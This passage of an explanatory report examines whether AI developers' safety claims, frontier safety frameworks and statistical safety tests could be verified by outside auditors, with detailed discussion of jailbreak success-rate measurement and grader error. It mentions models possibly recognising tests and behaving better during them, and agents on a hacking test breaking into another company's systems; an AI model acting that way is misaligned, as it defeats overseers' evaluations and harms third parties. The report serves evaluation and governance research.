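| Opus 5.5 matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card | From the text | A reader can compare the reported scores |
| Its rate of harmless replies to single requests is slightly lower than that of Opus 5 | With access | The checker needs the requests and the scoring rules |
| As an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested | With access | The checker also needs a version without the safeguards that customers get |
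| Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" | With access | The checker needs the testers' records and the definition of "critical" |
| Internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development | With access | The measures are inside the company |
| Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | No | The statement does not define an indication |
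| It can help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2) | No | The summary gives no level of performance that would count as CB-2 |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "is low" | No | The summary does not say how much risk would be too much |

"From the text" is a weak kind of check. Readers can confirm that Anthropic's summary agrees with its own scores, but they would have to run the tests to find out whether those scores are right.

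"With access" covers very different amounts of access. Anyone can pay to use a released model. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Anthropic published its harmful requests and scoring rules, a university laboratory could repeat the second test in the table for a modest sum. It could not repeat the third with an ordinary account, because Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it applies in production. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic went further and used a variant of the model with reduced safety training.

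The jailbreak statement describes the result of a search, so it would still be true if a critical jailbreak existed but nobody at Anthropic had found it. Readers could easily take it to mean that the model has no such weakness. An outsider who found a critical jailbreak would disprove that reading, but not the statement itself. An auditor with the testers' records could assess how hard they had looked.

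The claim about the pace of development includes a number, which helps, but an auditor would still have to decide how long "sustained" is and how much of any speed-up AI caused. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the newer models, reports that in November the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

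Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that outsiders can't tell what would have changed the verdict. In the biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, teams worked with the model on scenarios such as one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These numbers are informative, but a reader can't tell from them whether Anthropic should declare CB-2 reached if the estimate rose to 25 days for the next model and one report scored 5 for feasibility.

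Anthropic refers readers to the August *Risk Report* for its judgement that misalignment risk is low. The report breaks the argument into eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Critics can say exactly which step they reject, but they can't calculate the conclusion from the four supporting claims, because their combined strength depends on how much they overlap. Two of them rest on experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones. If models can recognise tests and behave better during them, both could be wrong in the same way. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

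Some claims depend on records that only the developer has. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an announcement published before Astra's release, says that retrospective testing led the company to believe its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". To check this, an outsider would need to replay the incident against those safeguards, using the incident logs and the old versions of the model and safeguards.

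A claim that passes a check today may need checking again later, because system cards change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) logged in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions in an appendix. A visible log like this is good practice. Anyone who cites a result from the card should give the date and the version of the test.

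### Do the reasons for secrecy cover what is missing?

Developers withhold material for three main reasons. The first is to prevent misuse, since a list of working jailbreaks, or of questions that draw out useful answers about nerve agents, would help people who want to cause harm. The second is to avoid contamination, because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. The third is commercial. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed, all of which a competitor would like to know.

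*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) adds privacy to the usual justifications for limiting access. It also warns that limited access makes it easier for a developer to misrepresent its system's performance, which a developer racing competitors may be tempted to do.

These are good reasons to keep dangerous prompts off the internet, but weaker reasons to withhold them from everyone. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that ethics boards already review confidential medical data and security specialists examine software flaws before the public hears of them. They propose letting developers choose between public release, confidential review and a narrower claim.

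The need for secrecy explains missing access better than it explains the other faults Chaudhury found. It also explains some of the gaps in test procedures, because a full description of a biology test might itself be hazardous. But a developer can usually report how many attempts it made, how many graders it used, how often they disagreed and which safeguards were on without revealing any test questions. Secrecy doesn't explain ambiguous wording. Anthropic could, for example, announce the feasibility score at which it would treat a model as CB-2 without teaching a would-be attacker anything about making a weapon.

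Anthropic's other defence is that AI changes too fast for developers to set a threshold. That is a fair reason not to fix one years ahead, but it does not explain why a developer that has just tested a model and judged the results acceptable could not say which results would have been unacceptable.

Companies also often leave out the reasoning that connects their test results to their conclusions, and secrecy doesn't explain this omission well. In 2025 *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because they usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though their models' scores in biology and hacking often seemed strong. Anthropic gives more of an explanation in its card for Opus 5.5, writing that the model shares several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1,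 and that these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This is more useful than a bare verdict because a biologist can dispute the reasoning.

No major developer adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, who cite the Transparency Index. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Developers could publish the percentage of overlapping questions for each test without releasing the questions or the training data.

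## Do company safety frameworks set thresholds an auditor could apply?

The system card doesn't say what would have counted as CB-2, so readers have to look in Anthropic's safety framework. Some thresholds in such frameworks include numbers, but the companies mostly haven't said how to measure those quantities. Each company also decides whether its own models have reached its thresholds. Two auditors using only the text could often agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold.

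### Automated AI research in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set thresholds for models that can do AI research, partly because faster research could bring on other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and the table shows the Critical level.

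| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress accelerates dramatically | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | In general terms, research ability that may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" if not properly managed |
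| Test | None fixed in advance | Evaluations that OpenAI develops or adopts | "Early warning evaluations", plus data on Google's own research progress |
| Value | Replacement at no more than five times the cost, or twice the baseline rate of progress | Five times the 2024 pace, "sustainably for several months" | "Alert thresholds", which Google may adjust |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google, consulting outside experts "as needed" |

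Anthropic has put the most work into wording its threshold. It defines "double the rate of progress" as one year in which AI advances as much as it would in two years at the baseline rate. In its example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple every year, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9) in one year.

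An auditor would still have to choose the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with the rate it would expect and with the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Suppose one auditor sets the baseline at ninefold a year and another, using different generations, sets it at twelvefold. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year for the first auditor and a 144-fold scaleup for the second. If the actual scaleup is 100-fold, they would disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, though neither has made a mistake. They might also use different measures, since the threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities" and the scaleup is only an illustration. They must also judge whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

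OpenAI's figure is easier to picture because it comes with an example of a generation, the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. That implies the step would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. But OpenAI decides what to release and what to call it, so an auditor would need another way to tell a new generation from an update. The lower level, High, has no number. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

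The two companies' figures could also lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. A developer that produced a generation every seven weeks would be moving nearly three times as fast as in 2024. If 2024 were a fair baseline and automation explained the change, the developer would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for acceleration but be well short of OpenAI's.

Google relies more openly on judgement. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and they can draw on test results, expert opinion and "other sources of information". When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may move the threshold, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but an auditor would need a record of the old and new values and the reason for the change.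 Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement.

The biology thresholds define who gets the help more clearly than how much help is too much. OpenAI's High level covers "meaningful" assistance to a novice with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons involves a well-funded team and a model that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Two auditors could recruit similar novices and give the comparison group the same 2021 tools. But if the model raised the share who completed a task from 10 to 18 per cent, the auditors could not determine from OpenAI's definition whether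 the help was meaningful.

A threshold can be more specific without a number. Meta describes one catastrophic outcome as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as being fully patched and requiring more than a password to log in. Auditors could build comparable networks, though they would still have to decide how many attempts to make and how many successes to tolerate.

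Anthropic's own verdict also helps determine whether an outsider reviews the evidence. The company must commission an external review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold, this requirement does not apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can still ask for a review.

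### OpenAI's first Critical verdict

OpenAI applied such a threshold in its decision about GPT-6 Astra. To count as Critical for cybersecurity, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI combined automated tests of Astra with expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

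This is impressive evidence of skill, but the published examples cover few kinds of system, and OpenAI has not said how many count as "many". An auditor who wanted to see ten could reasonably have withheld the verdict. OpenAI took the cautious view and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A less careful company could have used the same wording and evidence to conclude that its model was below the threshold.

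The required response is also open to interpretation. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it determined on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. In mid-August its largest planned training run was on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August and announced the Critical verdict on 1 September.

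OpenAI broke its own rule if the duty to halt began on 7 August and smaller-scale training counts as development. It may have complied if the duty began only with the formal verdict, by which time new controls were in place. Even in that case, an auditor would have to decide whether those controls amounted to a specified Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had already noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were unspecified.

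### Scoring twelve frameworks

Other companies' frameworks are vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each score runs from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for a commitment of the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will".

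Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft scored 18, which was also the median, and Cohere was last with 8. The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 51 per cent overall. It would score only 28 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, the group of criteria that includes thresholds, so companies have little good practice on thresholds to copy.

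Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues say a tolerance should cover both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The company should then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, and link them with an if-then rule. For example, if a model completes more than 5 per cent of simulated break-ins, its safeguards must stop at least 99 per cent of scripted misuse attempts (both figures are invented). The developer would also have to show why stopping that share of attempts keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

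Companies often describe thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions for them. OpenAI is a partial exception because it defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't specify how likely such harm may be, and promises only that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

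The companies all scored even lower, between 0 and 10 per cent, on finding risks that nobody has identified yet. An auditor who checked a model against every threshold in a framework would therefore learn little about dangers the framework doesn't list.

Several companies also judge risk partly by what their competitors do. Google, for instance, may count the risk from releasing a model as low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. This may fairly describe the risk the release adds, but it means the assessment of an unchanged model could change because a competitor released a similar one with few safeguards.

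The scores should be read with some caution. One researcher scored each criterion first and others reviewed the result, so the study does not show how often independent scorers would agree. The team acknowledges that the distinction between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is not always clear, but it published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree with it. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

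A high score would not guarantee a usable threshold either, because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good it was. A company could earn marks for a clear threshold set far too high.

Alaga and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to judge quality in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which sets out seven criteria with 21 indicators. The criteria cover whether a framework would work if followed, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. Graders mark the framework on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Under "credibility", for example, they ask whether a clear causal path leads from the company's tests and thresholds to an acceptable level of risk, whether evidence supports that path, and whether experts find it believable.

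These are better questions than whether a threshold exists, but they are harder to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues warn that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. They suggest applying the rubric through surveys, audits with confidential access, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. A Delphi study would have been particularly useful because the first grades would show how much experts agree before hearing each other's reasons. Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as proposed but not applied. They cite it as a motivation for assessing frameworks, but used their own, more detailed criteria instead of its grades.

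### When the threshold changes during the audit

Anthropic has changed its AI research threshold repeatedly. The first version, added in October 2024, covered models that could "significantly advance" AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

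Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. The threshold in version 3.0 was instead whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but something else slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed level. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

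Suppose an audit covers March to July 2026, and throughout that period AI doubles the productivity of Anthropic's researchers while the overall rate of progress stays the same. An auditor could reasonably have found the threshold crossed in March, but the same evidence would clearly have fallen short in late July. The change also affects how to read METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If METR was comparing Anthropic with a company that had no AI tools, even a factor of 3 would not show that the threshold had been crossed, because the overall rate of progress might not have doubled.

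An auditor could apply the wording in force on the date of each decision, then state whether the verdict would differ under the later wording. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing old versions of its policy and a log of changes. It described the April edits more frankly in the log than in the announcement on its website. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the log it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the AI research threshold.

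Other changes remove the thresholds themselves. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. An auditor could have reported this under the draft but would have had no comparable threshold to apply under the final version. xAI did not explain the deletion, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4 was the reason.

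OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. The first version had a Critical level for content that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" and wrote that the need for a wider response from society did not excuse OpenAI. Google still has critical levels for harmful manipulation, so the same ability could trigger a formal assessment at Google but not at OpenAI.

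The largest change is in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Since February 2026, it has presented its more ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

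Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, though it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Whichever view is right, an auditor could have found Anthropic in breach of the old commitment but could not find it in breach of a recommendation it makes to others.

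Auditors also have to check which document they are applying. OpenAI now has a second framework, written with legal requirements in mind. The *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that it and OpenAI's first framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A conclusion that a model is "below the threshold for catastrophic risk" would mean little unless it named the document and version.

### Would exact thresholds be premature?

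Companies can reasonably reply that exact thresholds would be arbitrary if set before anyone understood how test scores relate to real danger, and that developers might then aim at the numbers and neglect the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It explained that such tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

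Anthropic's first policy set a testing interval that was easy to audit but distorted the work. It required tests every three months, and a review of the first year found that one round had finished three days late, which an auditor could have confirmed from the dates. But Anthropic found that the deadline pushed staff towards frequent testing at the expense of better testing, so it extended the interval to six months.

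The same policy required a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that tests should give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and admitted that its methods could not predict it with confidence. This supports sceptics of precise thresholds, since an auditor could only have reported that nobody knew whether Anthropic had met the requirement. But because the policy stated a figure, readers could see a gap in the science that a promise of "adequate safety margins" would probably have hidden.

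OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench supports the worry about fixed tests. If OpenAI had set its threshold two years earlier as a score on that benchmark, Astra's 100 per cent might have reflected memory as much as skill. OpenAI's solution was to use a new set of flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, and a developer could commit to that approach in advance. The framework could require testers to use a given number of high-severity flaws disclosed in the previous three months, and fix the success rate at which a model fails. The same rule would then apply to new flaws in every test.

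The argument that the science is too immature for exact thresholds is weakest where a company already uses a number. OpenAI sets its threshold at five times the 2024 pace and Anthropic at twice the baseline, and neither figure follows from an established theory of how fast is too fast. Since both companies already accept somewhat arbitrary figures, they would lose little by also stating how they intend to measure the pace. Anthropic already sets exact requirements for its procedures: a risk report every three to six months, an unredacted copy for at least 200 employees, and public comments from external reviewers requested within 30 days. It also plans to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but that review will cover procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

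A developer could call its numerical thresholds provisional and revise them as the science improves. To guard against moving a threshold just as a model approaches it, the developer could promise to publish the model's result against the old threshold before adopting a new one. Under that rule, xAI would have had to report Grok 4's result against the draft thresholds first, and could then have argued that they were wrong.

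## Would the same safety test give the same result twice?

Even an exact threshold would not guarantee that two auditors agree, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a framework counts a model as dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and Model Y has a true success rate of 15 per cent on such tasks. The correct verdict is that Model Y is below the threshold, but each auditor has about an 11 per cent chance of counting 20 or more successes. The chance that two auditors reach opposite verdicts is therefore 2 × 0.11 × 0.89, or about one in five, even if neither makes a mistake.

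The usual measure of this kind of luck is the standard error. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that succeeds on half of 400 tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a score of 50 per cent on 400 tasks has a margin of about 5 points either way. On 100 tasks the margin is about 10 points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

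The margin of error is wider when comparing two results, because chance affects both. If two teams each run 400 tasks on a model with a true rate of 50 per cent, their scores will differ by more than 7 points about one time in twenty, and by more than 5 points about one time in six. So even if both teams follow a protocol perfectly, their results will fairly often differ by more than a promised margin of 5 points.

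### More tasks, or a third verdict

The table shows what happens to Model Y, with its true rate of 15 per cent, under four versions of the test.

| Test | "Reached" | "Undecided" | "Not reached" | Two auditors reach opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, cut-off at 20 | 11% | – | 89% | 19% |
| 400 tasks, cut-off at 80 | 0.4% | – | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 100 tasks, undecided from 14 to 27 | under 0.1% | 65% | 35% | under 0.1% |
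| 400 tasks, undecided from 67 to 93 | under 0.1% | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks almost eliminates the disagreement, but only because 15 per cent is well below the threshold. If the true rate were 18 per cent, two auditors would reach opposite verdicts about 45 per cent of the time with 100 tasks and about 27 per cent of the time with 400. At exactly 20 per cent, they would disagree about half the time, however many tasks they ran. A larger test narrows the range of true rates at which auditors often disagree, but some models will always fall within that range.

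An "undecided" verdict makes contradictions rare even for those models. The bands in the table are wide enough that a model with a true rate of exactly 20 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of a "reached" verdict and at most a 5 per cent chance of a "not reached" one. Two auditors therefore contradict each other less than half a per cent of the time, whatever the true rate. However, a 100-task test usually leaves Model Y undecided, and in about 45 per cent of cases only one of the two auditors will be undecided. That is less serious than a contradiction, but it still makes the reports harder to act on.

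A framework with an undecided band also has to specify what happens to a model that falls in it. If the developer may release the model, the developer has a reason to prefer small tests, which leave more results undecided. If the developer must treat the model as having reached the threshold, the developer has a reason to prefer larger tests, as was the case with Model X.

### Randomness in the model's answers

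A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. An automated grader classed each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the class changed at least once for 18 to 28 per cent of requests. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature zero and 90.3 per cent at the highest temperature tested.

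Stability varied widely by type of request. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, presumably because the model had no clear rule to follow, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm counted as unstable. Larger models may behave more consistently than these four. An auditor worried about nerve agents should therefore not assume that a quarter of the verdicts would change.

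*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12 to 58 per cent of replies were identical from one run to the next at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. Replies can differ because servers process several requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which a server adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change one word, and the rest of the reply then changes too. The verdict changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases, and those changes nearly cancelled out.

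Totals are generally steadier than individual verdicts. In one check for *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents, researchers ran 60 cases three times. The overall attack success rate stayed fairly stable, but only 16 of the 30 categories had the same number of successes in all three runs. This is not surprising with an average of two cases per category, and the researchers advise against treating the results as a precise ranking of categories. Totals can still mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers ran a refusal benchmark five times on the same model and found enough variation that a "lucky" or "unlucky" run might change how someone interprets the results.

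Evaluators can average out much of this randomness by repeating each request, but combining the replies by majority vote can hide unsafe ones. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20, a majority vote counts it as a refusal, even though an attacker could use any of the other three replies.

### The same questions or similar ones

The calculation for Model Y assumed that the model had the same 15 per cent chance of completing every task. In practice, some tasks are easy for a model and others are impossible. If Model Y always completed 15 of the 100 tasks and never completed the other 85, every auditor who used those tasks would count exactly 15.

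Even with such perfect repeatability, an unlucky choice of tasks could give the wrong result. Suppose another model could complete 25 per cent of the tasks in a large pool, and an outside body drew 100 tasks from it at random. About one draw in ten would contain 19 or fewer tasks that the model could do. Every auditor who used such a draw would wrongly find the model below the threshold.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, published their work as NIST AI 800-3.

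The common way to calculate a margin of error is to divide the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. This suits generalised accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general. An auditor can use the narrower margin just to confirm a developer's published score, but needs the wider one to judge whether the model can hack small companies, because attackers will also target networks that weren't in the test.

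A single score also hides how the errors are distributed. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83 per cent. When reading simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were harder than others. When spotting logical fallacies, they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Adding questions would help more with the first task, and repeating each question would help more with the second.

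Keller and colleagues also tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is. The method gave narrower margins for generalised accuracy but relies on more assumptions about the data. Two auditors who used it with different assumptions could get different margins from the same answers.

### One attempt or a hundred

Safety tests often look for rare events, which a test with too few trials can easily miss. If a model's safeguards hold in all 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, because at that rate 300 trials would produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

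If a model's safeguards fail on 1 per cent of attack attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A developer who counts single attempts and a critic who counts sets of 100 could therefore honestly report success rates of 1 per cent and 63 per cent for the same model.

Nobody can reliably convert one figure into the other, either. Suppose one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The success rate per attempt is again 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each request, still only 1 per cent of the requests have worked. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, shows that real models can fall between these extremes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3 per cent of the combinations of scenario and attack in one run, and on 11 per cent at least once in ten runs. If every combination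 had carried the same independent 3 per cent risk in each run, the ten-run figure would have been 26 per cent. For the much older GPT-4o, failures rose from 23 to 51 per cent, whereas the same assumption of equal, independent risk would have given 93 per cent. Evaluators who want to know the risk from a persistent attacker therefore have to measure it with repeated attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that researchers often compare attack success rates computed in different ways. Huang and colleagues, for example, reported that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for an established method called GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 replies to each harmful request, under 49 different settings, and had a scoring program pick the most promising one. For GCG, they generated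 one reply. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies for each request under each setting. The success rate per attempt stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. The settings that Huang and colleagues thought had made the model more vulnerable had mostly made repeated attempts more likely to succeed at least once.

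In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same harmful questions 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. For 83 per cent of the questions, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent with about the same number of attempts. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the graders differed, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, anyone who reports that a sophisticated attack works should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain question.

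Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of success rates from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), such as when a developer announces that a new model is harder to jailbreak than the last one. They recommend that researchers define the attacker, the requests and the meaning of success before they compare anything. They don't object to red-teaming that aims only to find examples of weaknesses. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts it took to find.

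### The grader

A person or program has to decide whether each reply counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers made 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. One grader counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. It found at least one such reply for every goal, a success rate of 100 per cent. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they put the rate at about 42 per cent. Some of the replies the grader had counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

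Repeated attempts magnify a grader's mistakes as well as a model's. If a grader wrongly counts only 1 per cent of harmless replies as harmful and judges 100 independent replies to each request, it will find at least one "success" for about 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gives harmful help.

A grader can also be harsher on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a grader will report on average:

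measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80 per cent of replies correctly for each. Yet it would report success rates of 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other. These figures imply that it catches 76 per cent of real successes against the first system and counts 16 per cent of failures as successes, while against the second it catches 90 per cent and miscounts 30 per cent. Sending a thousand more requests would make the wrong figures more precise without correcting them. They therefore want researchers to report a grader's error rates separately for each system and each type of attack.

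The example is hypothetical, but Larsen found a real difference between graders when two language models graded Llama 3.1 8B's replies using the same rubric. The verdict changed for 32 per cent of requests with one grader and 27 per cent with the other. The choice of grader can therefore affect measurements of instability as well as safety.

### Wording, tools and effort

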